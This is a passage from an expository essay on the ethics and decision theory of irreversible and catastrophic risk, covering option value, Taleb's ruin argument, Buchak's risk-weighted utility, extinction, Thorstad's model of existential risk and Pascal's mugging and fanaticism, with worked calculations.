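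Sunstein doubts that this captures everything people mean by irreversible harm. People who mourn the loss of a species of tiger think that something unique is gone and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, not just that the loss was expensive. He insists, though, that being unique doesn't make a thing infinitely valuable. People love their friends but won't pay an unlimited amount to see them. Governments also put an implicit price on an endangered species when they decide how much to spend on it, whether they want to or not.

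This is a problem about units of harm, and it is more serious for the expected-harm view than option value is. If there is no fact about how many ruined harbours are as bad as the loss of all tigers, the formula can't rank the two threats even when their probabilities are known exactly. Sunstein doesn't go this far. He wants officials to assign values with a proper understanding of what they are valuing, but admits that this gives them no method.

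### Precautions that nobody can undo

Suppose a coastal town can build a sea wall for 60, which it could never recover. There is an even chance that the sea will rise enough to do damage of 100, and the town will know in ten years, before any damage happens, whether it will. Building now costs 60. Never building costs 50 on average. Waiting, and then building only if the sea is going to rise that much, costs 60 half the time, or 30 on average.

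This has the same structure as the forest example, but here the chance to learn is a reason to *postpone* the precaution. Option value favours whichever choice leaves the other open, and that isn't always the cautious choice. But if floods during the ten years would do more than 30 of damage on average, and the wall would prevent them, the town should build at once.

Sunstein recognises the problem and says that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Companies can't recover most of the money they spend on cleaner equipment. Cutting the use of fossil fuels may lead to more nuclear power, which could also do permanent harm. Fisher wrote that, in the abstract, it isn't clear whether uncertainty about the climate is a reason to delay spending on emissions cuts or to bring it forward. Economic models of pollutants that build up over time show the same tension, and the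 answer depends on how large the uncertainty is and what it is about. In 2008 Sunstein judged that the permanent losses from climate change did justify the permanent costs of greater cuts. That judgement rests on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side, which the expected-harm view already requires us to weigh.

Safety measures can be among the hardest things to reverse. *Reversible experiments*, a paper on burying highly radioactive waste deep underground, proposes that a technology is reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can undo its undesirable consequences. It concludes that deep burial can't be considered reversible, despite the attention engineers have given to making the waste retrievable.

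American courts often halted projects that threatened permanent environmental damage, but they made an exception where a halt would itself do such damage. In one dispute that Sunstein mentions, stopping the use of a logging road might have prevented the removal of diseased trees, and the infection could then have spread through national forests. Waiting would not have kept the options open in that case, because conditions were already getting worse.

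Keeping options open also raises the question of who pays. The economist Thomas Schelling objected to making people today pay for the problems of future generations, who will almost certainly be richer. Sunstein agrees that this strengthens the case for waiting, but notes that delay may leave those richer people with fewer choices. He adds that the cost of keeping options open can fall mostly on the poor. Strict limits on emissions might burden India and China heavily, for example, although poor countries also stand to gain most from a stable climate. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, treats preserving options and avoiding irreversible planetary loss as matters of justice between generations. The paper does not settle how far into the future such justice extends, or what to do when protecting one of the planet's systems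 puts another at risk.

### The ruin argument

The risk theorist Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and their colleagues reject this sort of weighing for the worst permanent losses. Their 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defines ruin as a loss from which a system can't recover, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't keep playing, or a species goes extinct. They accept cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but they think people should avoid any action that could bring ruin on a global scale, however large its benefits.

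One part of their argument is about repetition. Suppose that an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin in each year that people have survived so far. The probability of ruin within *n* years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A 1% yearly risk of disaster compounds to about 10% over a decade, 63% over a century and more than 99% over 500 years. Someone who judges each year separately may dismiss the risk every time, even though disaster is very likely in the long run.

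So repetition doesn't always favour maximising expected value, as it did in the choices between roads and dams. A gambler who stakes everything on each round, with a 60% chance of doubling his money and a 40% chance of losing it all, multiplies his expected wealth by 1.2 each time. After 20 rounds his expected wealth is about 38 times his original stake, but the chance that he has anything left is about 1 in 27,000. Bernoulli's point that extra money matters less to the rich gives him a good reason to stop. Someone who counts every life equally has no such reason when the stakes are lives, and must either accept bets like these or give up the expected-value rule for such bets.

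Taleb and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. Their conclusion depends on several further assumptions.

A small risk of ruin grows towards certainty only if people keep taking it. A 1% risk taken once stays at 1%. Taleb and colleagues reply that whoever finds one such risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too. That is a good warning to anyone who accepts small risks one by one, but people can also keep count and stop. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, an article on Read's website, says that a man who jumps off a two-storey building enough times will die. But it also says that ruin is certain "if the action that is ruinous is continued", and the man can stop after the first jump.

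For ruin to become certain in the long run, the yearly risks must also add up to a total that grows without limit. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance of ruin over all time is just under 2%. If it falls by only a twentieth of its current level each year, the chance is about 18%. So an activity that starts with a 1% risk but that people quickly learn to make safe is much less likely to end in ruin than one whose risk stays at 1% a year.

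A society that takes the repetition argument seriously could limit its total risk. To keep the chance of ruin over a century below 10%, a constant yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.105%. For the same 10% limit over 1,000 years, it would have to stay below about 0.0105%. These limits are demanding, but a society can meet them without treating every risk of ruin as a certainty.

Finally, the alternative must not carry its own risk of ruin. Suppose that a technology has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing ruin, but that people who refuse it face a 0.3% yearly chance from another danger that the technology would have removed. Over a century, the chance of ruin is about 10% with the technology and 26% without it. Neither choice eliminates the risk of ruin, so the sensible choice is the smaller risk. Taleb and colleagues allow that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived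 natural variations for 3 billion years. That helps only when the alternative is to leave things as nature had them, so it doesn't help a society that already faces dangers of its own making.

### Whether ruin is an infinite harm

The other part of the argument would rule out even a single exposure to a tiny risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts for ever, so they conclude that the harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it.

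By this measure, even the permanent loss of one small wood with no wildlife would do infinite harm. Taleb and colleagues avoid this in practice by reserving their principle for complete destruction, but that restriction doesn't follow from summing harm over time. They also say that potential gains are necessarily finite, but if permanent harms add up without limit, permanent benefits should too. Eradicating a disease spares every later generation from it, so a ban that permanently prevented eradication would also do infinite harm.

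The harm from ruin is probably not endless. Life on Earth will end eventually as the Sun grows hotter, so destroying it now would cut short a very long but finite future. Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild and there is still a future to value. But that only requires the harm to be very large. An analyst could treat total destruction as a thousand or a million times as bad as the loss of a tenth and still multiply that harm by its probability.

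Infinite harm also makes the most important comparisons impossible. In the example of the two dangers, a 0.1% chance and a 0.3% chance of infinite harm both have infinite expected harm, so expected harm can't be used to rank them, although everyone would prefer the smaller chance. A rule that minimised the chance of ruin would handle this case, but it would also have people give up any benefit for the slightest reduction in that chance.

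The same difficulty affects the paper's application to genetically modified crops. Taleb and colleagues would leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local, but would put severe limits on these crops. They argue that modified plants can spread uncontrollably and breed with wild ones, and that farmers increase the danger by growing a single crop over huge areas. This is a reason to think that a mistake could spread widely, but it doesn't show how the mistake would end in ruin, and Taleb and colleagues describe the downsides as unknown. They would say that they don't have to show it, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the crops. But growing a few conventional varieties everywhere is also risky, as they acknowledge when they discuss the Irish potato famine. Deciding whether a ban makes ruin less likely therefore requires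 comparing the chance of ruin with and without the modified crops.

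## Whether catastrophes count for more than their expected harm

Most disasters fall far short of ruin, but people often treat one large disaster as worse than many small accidents that kill more people in total. After a train accident at Kaprun killed 155 people, Austria observed two days of national mourning. Road accidents killed 552 people there in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson asks whether 155 deaths in one accident are worse than 155 deaths spread over a hundred accidents, and whether society should do more to prevent the single accident. On the expected-harm view, the answer to both questions is no, unless the single accident does some further harm.

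### What makes a loss a catastrophe

Whether an event is a catastrophe depends on which group is considered. A toddler's death is usually a catastrophe for the parents but not for society. The Kaprun accident was a catastrophe for Austria, or at least for the state of Salzburg, but not for the world. The Spanish flu, which may have killed 50 to 100 million people, was a catastrophe for the world. So an official who wants to give catastrophes extra weight has to decide which groups' catastrophes to include. For example, a flood that wipes out a village takes everything from the villagers but kills only a tiny share of the country's people.

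Stefánsson compares three definitions:

- The philosopher Martin Peterson draws a line. An outcome is catastrophic for a person or a society if its value to them is at or below a certain level.
- The decision analyst Ralph Keeney compares risks instead of outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death.
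- Richard Posner requires a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with the events before it.

None of these gives a reason to think that badness jumps at some number of deaths. An outcome just past Peterson's line can be only slightly worse than one just short of it. Posner contrasts a disaster with the ordinary life before it, not with a slightly smaller disaster, and Kaprun would have been just as shocking with 154 deaths. Rules based on a line can also lead to terrible decisions. A government that cared only about avoiding disasters with 1,000 or more deaths would accept 999 certain deaths to remove a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000.

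Harm can grow faster than the number of deaths when those deaths have further effects. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors that would find it very hard to attract new ones. Losing both is much more than twice as bad as losing one, because a single surviving doctor could still treat patients. But the extra harm falls on the patients, and a full count of the harm would include it.

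### What the extra weight might be for

Someone who says that a catastrophe is worse than its expected harm could mean any of these things:

- The count is incomplete, because large disasters have knock-on effects that a simple death toll misses.
- Badness grows faster than the number of victims, so the thousandth death adds more than the first.
- Risk itself deserves extra weight, so a small chance of a great loss matters more than its size multiplied by its probability.

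Adding the knock-on effects only corrects the calculation of expected harm. The earlier dam had a 1-in-1,000 chance of drowning 20,000 people, so the expected harm was 20 deaths. If the flood would also destroy a hospital, and 2,000 others would die for lack of treatment, the expected harm is 22 deaths.

If badness grows faster than the number of victims, analysts can still multiply harm by probability, but they can't measure harm just by counting deaths. Suppose that killing *n* people is *n*² times as bad as killing one. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is then a million times as bad as one certain death. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2, it is about four times as bad. Small differences in this assumption can decide which threat a government deals with, so it needs a good reason. Analysts can directly count the knock-on effects of large disasters, such as destroyed communities,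 overwhelmed hospitals and fallen governments. Once they have done so, it is hard to see why a person who dies alongside a million others loses more than a person who dies alone.

### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

Governments might also need a special rule for catastrophes because they calculate badly or act too late. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe is possible. As with his principle for irreversible harm, the main example is climate change, but he also applies this one to avian flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism. He gives it three foundations:

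1. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.
2. Politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come only in the distant future.
3. Risk differs from uncertainty, in which nobody knows the probabilities.

The points about misjudgement and delay show that governments may do less about catastrophes than expected harm would justify, not that catastrophes matter more than their expected harm. An official who ignores the dam because it will probably hold has underestimated an expected harm of 20 deaths. The official could correct that mistake by calculating the expected harm and acting on it, without a special principle for catastrophes. The point about uncertainty is different, because nobody can calculate expected harm without probabilities.

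People can also give catastrophes too much weight. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) notes that Sunstein elsewhere traces the precautionary principle to an irrational tendency to focus on a harm's size and pay too little attention to its probability. The two diagnoses can both be right, since people may neglect a slow danger like warming and overreact to a vivid one like terrorism. But a rule requiring officials to guard against the worst case will help only with dangers they would otherwise neglect.

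### Buchak's weights

Buchak defends the claim that risk deserves extra weight. She thinks two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably disagree about which gamble to take, because one cares more about making sure things don't go too badly and the other about keeping a chance that they go very well. Expected utility theory allows only one way of balancing these aims.

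Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function *r* that describes a person's attitude to risk. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. Take a gamble that gives a better outcome with probability *p* and a worse one otherwise, and write *u* for how good each outcome is. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, gives the value of the gamble as:

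$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,[\,u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\,]$$

The calculation starts from the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². If that person values every dollar equally, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to them, rather than the expected $50. With more than two outcomes, the calculation goes from the worst to the best, adding each improvement weighted by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well.

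Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100 and a 99% chance of losing nothing. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the value is −100 + 0.99² × 100 = −100 + 98.01 = −1.99. The cautious person therefore considers this risk as bad as a certain loss of 1.99, although the expected loss is 1.

This change at most doubles the weight on the worse outcome if *r*(*p*) = *p*², since a probability *q* of that outcome then gets a weight of 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*². The one-in-a-million threat to 8 billion people would count as just under 16,000 deaths instead of 8,000. The weight on a 1% chance of losing one dollar would also nearly double, because the weights depend on how likely an outcome is and how it ranks among the alternatives, not on how large the loss is. Someone could choose a more cautious function, but Buchak tentatively suggests that caring about the worse half of the possibilities five times as much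 as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. The function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5 comes near that limit, and it multiplies a small chance of disaster by at most 2.5.

The weights also make it especially valuable to eliminate a danger completely. Stefánsson asks whether cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to zero is worth more than cutting it from 51% to 50%. On the expected-harm view, the two cuts are worth the same. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the cut from 1% to zero is worth about twice as much as the cut from 51% to 50%.

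### Choosing for people not yet born

Buchak applies the theory to a simplified choice about climate policy. The table gives her figures for future people, with the last column worked out for *r*(*p*) = *p*².

| Policy | Chance of drastic warming | Value if it happens | Value if it doesn't | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow emissions | 5% | −10,000 | 500 | −25 | −524 |
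| Limit emissions | 1% | −10,000 | 0 | −100 | −199 |

Ordinary expected value favours allowing emissions, because the near-certain benefit of 500 slightly outweighs the extra risk. A moderate amount of caution reverses the result. Buchak argues that governments should make the cautious choice because they don't know how future people feel about risk. She says that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, you need your passengers' permission to drive them with broken seatbelts, but not to arrive late because you were mending the belts.

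In Buchak's example, people alive now bear much less of the harm and would favour allowing emissions even with these weights. She replies that future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, so their presumed preference should prevail.

Buchak's argument assumes that a person who ends up in a disaster can complain that nobody prevented it, but a person who ends up fairly well off can't complain that a bolder choice would have made them richer. She admits that she doesn't know why this should be so, and decision theory doesn't obviously suggest it. She relies on the fact that it fits how people choose for others. It fits well in the seatbelt case, where caution delays the passengers by a few minutes, but less clearly when caution would keep future people poor.

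### The objection from independence

Buchak's theory conflicts with the independence axiom, under which a possibility that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example of preferences that violate the axiom in 1953. Many people would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. But they would also rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

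The choice involving a certain million differs from the other choice only in that an 89% chance of $1 million replaces an 89% chance of nothing in both options. According to the axiom, that change should not affect which option someone prefers. No way of assigning utilities to the three sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility, but Buchak's theory allows them. Suppose that $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million, and that *r*(*p*) = *p*². If $1 million counts as 1, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. The certain million is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.9901.

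Defenders of expected utility can say that such preferences are irrational. Buchak replies that the standard axioms leave out a legitimate concern with the overall shape of a gamble. In *Risk and Tradeoffs* she discusses a related axiom, which requires that if an improvement in one part of a gamble makes up for a sacrifice in another, it must always do so. Suppose a cautious person is betting on a coin and will get less if it lands heads. She might give up $20 on tails to gain $10 on heads, because that raises the worst result. If heads already pays more, she might refuse the same exchange. Buchak argues that she values the dollars consistently but cares more about improving the worst result than the best. Buchak therefore requires consistency only between gambles in which the possible events have the same order from worst to best.

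This explains why someone might violate the axiom, but it doesn't by itself answer Carlsmith's argument that violators can pay to swap tickets and then pay again to swap back. Buchak says people should evaluate whole sequences of choices instead of each choice alone. Someone who did that would see that the two swaps cost two dollars and lead back to the original ticket. But after the first coin lands heads, she may still want to swap back, so she has to keep to a plan she would no longer choose. Much of the dispute is about whether a rational person would do that.

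Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. A common approach is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than simply getting nothing. Buchak doesn't think these redescriptions succeed. If they do, risk aversion becomes another part of an outcome's value. That would save the expected utility formula, but not a version of the expected-harm view that counts only deaths.

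### Dying together and dying separately

Suppose 100 people work in a factory and each has a 1% chance of dying there this year. The danger might come from separate, independent accidents or from a single explosion that would kill everyone.

| | Separate accidents | One explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's risk | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more die | 0.3% | 1% |
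| Chance that all 100 die | practically zero | 1% |

A person who is averse to catastrophes will prefer the separate accidents, even though no worker is safer and somebody is much more likely to die. If the weights *r*(*p*) = *p*² apply to the total number of deaths, the explosion counts as 1.99 deaths and the separate accidents as about 1.52.

A planner who used those weights could make everyone less safe. Suppose that a new process would remove the risk of an explosion but give each worker an independent 1.3% chance of dying. With the weights applied, this new risk counts as about 1.9 deaths, so the planner would adopt the process, even though it raises every worker's risk and increases expected deaths from 1 to 1.3. Workers who cared only about their own survival would all vote against it. This is a serious drawback of catastrophe aversion, at least where the explosion would have no further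 effects on the workers' families or their town.

Buchak's argument about the climate avoids this result because it applies the weights to each person's own prospects, not to the total number of deaths. Every worker faces a 1% risk of death in either case, so someone reasoning this way would have no preference between the explosion and the separate accidents.

Aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with fairness. Keeney discussed this conflict in 1980, and Stefánsson illustrates it with the two doctors. Suppose that either Ann will die for certain, or Ann and Bob will each face an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Spreading the risk is fairer to Ann, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die, so someone who wants above all to avoid that outcome should let Ann die.

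A short calculation shows how deep the conflict goes. Count one death as 1 and two deaths as *b*. Ann's certain death then counts as 1, while the shared risk has a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times b$$

This is less than 1 only if *b* is less than 2. So if someone prefers to share the risk, and compares the options by averaging a measure of badness that depends only on the number of deaths, they must think two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. Aversion to catastrophe requires thinking two deaths are more than twice as bad. In the factory, the least catastrophic way to have one expected death would be to pick one worker and make sure he died.

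Few people who worry about catastrophes would accept that. They can avoid it by treating fairness as a separate value, so that how bad a risk is depends on who bears it as well as on how many might die. They can then care about both fairness and catastrophe, but they have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Extinction

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war causes 80 million more deaths, which makes it about 1% worse by the number of deaths. Parfit thought it many times worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild over several centuries, while extinction would end science and art and prevent the people who might have lived later from ever existing.

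Parfit's judgement doesn't require giving catastrophes extra weight, since someone who counts the loss of future lives as a harm can reach it by adding up the harms. But it is controversial whether preventing people from ever existing is a harm. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that extinction is naturally an enormous loss if the value of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people. Those who give very strong priority to preventing suffering may not think extinction bad at all, and some people think it would be an improvement because of the harm that humans do to other animals. Calculating probabilities cannot settle these disagreements. Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, similarly says that whether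 a small chance of climate disaster should dominate policy depends on a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be.

Greaves also shows why an existential catastrophe should not be defined simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, so only a *premature* end could be a catastrophe. If humans evolved into another intelligent and sentient species, the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a loss. And some disasters could be about as bad as extinction without killing everyone, such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most people lived in misery. People who doubt that extinction would be bad can still regard such a dictatorship as a catastrophe.

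Some philosophers argue that because the future could be so large, the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. If so, it is hard to say when a government should stop spending on reducing such risks. Munthe (2019) argues in *The Black Hole Challenge* that an existential risk seems to justify unlimited spending even on finding out more about it, and so could use up the resources for every other project. Giving progressively more weight to larger harms, which he had considered in earlier work, makes the problem worse. He sees more promise in a rule that makes options with much more serious risks far harder to justify when a "good enough" option is available.

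### How continuing danger shrinks the future

David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* questions whether reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People who stress the importance of existential risk often say that the risk is very high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, because humanity would then probably not survive long enough to enjoy the future that makes its survival so important.

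In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction (here *r* is a number, not Buchak's function). The expected value of the centuries after this one's risk has passed is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

With a 20% risk per century, this comes to only 4*v*. With a 0.1% risk, it is 999*v*.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't affect later risks. They raise the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the benefit is *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5*v*, while halving a 2% risk adds 1 point to the chance of a future worth 50*v*. Both are worth half a century of human life. If people can remove the same number of percentage points from either risk,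 doing so is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2%.

Allowing later centuries to be better than this one increases the benefit, but mostly when the risk is low. These are the results in *High risk, low reward* for cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |

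If every century had the same value *v* and the risk started at 20% per century, even a measure that cut the risk by a tenth, to 18%, in *every* century would be worth only five-ninths of *v*.

Thorstad thinks the best reply is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16*v*. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4*v*. He compares this to the situation of a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

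Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Those who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce the risk enough. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, the danger could end as societies grow richer and spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting one authority in control of the risks.

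This argument has limits. A tenth of the value of a century in which billions of people live is still enormous, even though a benefit of *fv* is not astronomical. A small chance that the risk will soon become very low can also matter a great deal, since most of the expected value comes from the long futures this would allow. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, that possibility alone adds about 16*v* to the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

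Continuing danger also narrows the gap in harm between Parfit's two wars. If the survivors of the lesser war needed five centuries to rebuild, and faced a 20% risk of extinction in each, they would have only a 33% chance of surviving that long. The war that killed everyone would still be worse, but much of what it destroyed would probably have been lost anyway.

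## Very small chances of enormous harm

If humanity has a long future ahead of it, a threat to that future can outrank ordinary threats even when it is extremely unlikely. Suppose that one threat has a one-in-ten-billion chance of costing 10¹⁵ lives, which is 125,000 times the number of people now alive. Another threat will certainly kill 10,000 people. The expected harm of the first is

$$10^{-10} \times 10^{15} = 10^{5} = 100{,}000 \text{ deaths}$$

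On the expected-harm view, the first threat is therefore ten times as serious as the second. A government that could remove only one of them should remove the first and let 10,000 people die, even though there is a 99.99999999% chance that removing the first would achieve nothing.

Almost all of the 10¹⁵ lives belong to people who do not exist yet. If only people now alive count, no threat can kill more than 8 billion, and a one-in-ten-billion chance of killing them all has an expected harm of 0.8 deaths. Someone who denies that preventing future lives is a harm can therefore reject this example. The general problem remains, because the formula sets no limit on the size of other harms, such as suffering that lasts for a very long time.

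### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that even a small chance of eternal bliss makes it worth trying to believe in God. In a dialogue that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed mugger applies this reasoning to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising to use magic to give him an astronomical reward in return. Philosophers call the problem "Pascal's mugging".

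The argument can use a threat instead of a promise. Suppose a stranger says that he will kill 10¹⁵ people by magic unless you give him $10. You think this is almost impossible, but if you give it even a one-in-ten-billion chance, refusing has an expected harm of 100,000 deaths. If you think the chance is a million times smaller, he can just as easily threaten a million times as many people.

One reply is that the more deaths someone threatens to cause, the less you believe him. If your probability at least halves each time he doubles the number, he gains nothing by exaggerating. This is reasonable up to a point, since a liar can name any number he likes. But to resist every such threat, however large, your probability would have to keep falling at least that fast forever. You would have to be more certain that he can't kill 10¹⁰⁰ people than almost anyone is of anything.

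Bostrom meant the story as an objection to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh a modest one that is certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the version for losses. For any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* such that it is better to suffer *x* for certain than to face *y* with probability *p*. The expected-harm view implies this if harms have no maximum size, because on that view the chance of *y* is worse whenever *y* is larger than *x*/*p*. If *x* is 10,000 deaths and *p* is one in ten billion, any loss of more than 10¹⁴ lives is large enough.

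### A series of small trade-offs

Giving up the expected-harm view isn't enough to avoid fanaticism, which also follows from much weaker assumptions. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps the ticket would give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

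The same reasoning applies to harms:

1. Start with 10,000 certain deaths.
2. A 99.9% chance of 100,000 deaths seems worse.
3. Multiply the deaths by ten again and cut the probability by another 0.1%. That seems worse still.
4. After 23,015 such steps, the probability is below one in ten billion, and the number of deaths is a 1 followed by 23,019 zeros.
5. If each prospect is worse than the one before, the last is worse than the first.

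This argument assumes only that a large enough increase in harm can always make up for a slight fall in its probability, and that "worse than" is transitive, as the axioms of expected utility require preferences to be. It doesn't require multiplying harm by probability. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, their word for fanatical. It may be *timid*, so that at some point a slight change in probability outweighs any change in the size of the harm. Or it may give up transitivity.

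The argument shows that some harm is large enough, but not that 10¹⁵ deaths are. To get from 10,000 deaths to 10¹⁵ in the same number of steps, each step would have to lower the probability by 0.1% and raise the number of deaths by only 0.11%. Few people would find it obvious that every such step makes things worse. So someone can accept fanaticism and still reject the expected-harm view's conclusion about the two threats at the start.

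A timid theory might put a limit on badness, so that beyond some point further deaths or years of suffering add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe about harms, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Accepting a limit also encourages another kind of reckless gamble. Suppose 10 billion years of suffering are already close to the limit, and a coin toss will bring either those years or an hour of pleasure. Someone who accepts the limit should agree to lengthen the suffering to 10⁸⁰ years in return for one more second of pleasure if the coin lands the other way.

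Buchak's risk weights don't solve the problem either, because they change how much a small probability counts but still let a large enough harm outweigh any certain loss. For a cautious person they make the problem slightly worse, since with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the threat to 10¹⁵ lives counts as nearly 200,000 deaths.

### Wilkinson's defence

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because expected value requires it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for it without relying on expected value, and argues that the alternatives are even harder to accept.

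One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns scale. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-ten-billion chance of harm, however large the harm, is never worse than 10,000 certain deaths. If they think such a chance could be worse than one certain death, they must reverse that verdict when the deaths on both sides are multiplied by 10,000, even though the odds haven't changed. If they think it could never be worse than one certain death, or even a certain broken finger, then somewhere between one in ten billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no harm at the lower one is worse than the slightest harm at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks both results are absurd. A person who believes that badness has a limit can accept the first, because on that view 10,000 times as many deaths need not be 10,000 times as bad.

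Another argument starts from the idea that events nobody can influence should not affect a choice. *Tiny probabilities of great value* sets out a simple form of it, which also works with small numbers. Suppose one measure is certain to save 1 life and another has a 2% chance of saving 99. On a distant planet that nobody here can influence, some other number of lives will be saved. There is a 2% chance that the number is zero, and a 1% chance of each number from 1 to 98. The risky measure works in exactly the cases in which the planet's number is zero. The totals for both places are then:

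| Total lives saved | Chance with the certain measure | Chance with the risky measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Each number from 2 to 98 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

The only difference is that the risky measure replaces a 1% chance of saving 1 life with a 1% chance of saving 99. It must therefore be better overall by stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If the planet is irrelevant to the choice, the risky measure must also be better when we consider only the lives saved here. With larger numbers, the same argument shows that any chance of saving enough lives, however small, is better than saving one life for certain.

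Wilkinson's favourite version replaces the planet with the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which historians still know little. Someone who rejects fanaticism but is uncertain enough about how well life went there must sometimes prefer the risky option, even though they know they would stop preferring it if they learned the truth, whatever it was. It seems irrational to need years of archaeology to reach a judgement that every possible finding would support.

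### Russell's criticism

Russell shows that the general principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions. Suppose someone tosses a dime until it lands heads. Game W saves 2 lives if the dime lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Game X has the same probabilities but always saves one fewer life (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is clearly better than X. If distant events are irrelevant, playing W both here and on a distant planet must also be better than playing X in both places.

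But a coin toss can link the two X games. On heads, the game here saves 1 life, and the distant one saves one fewer than twice as many as W would. On tails, the games swap roles. Each still has a 1/2 chance of saving 1 life, a 1/4 chance of saving 3, and so on, as X should. Together, however, they always save exactly twice as many lives as W, just as two games of W do, so the supposedly better pair is no better.

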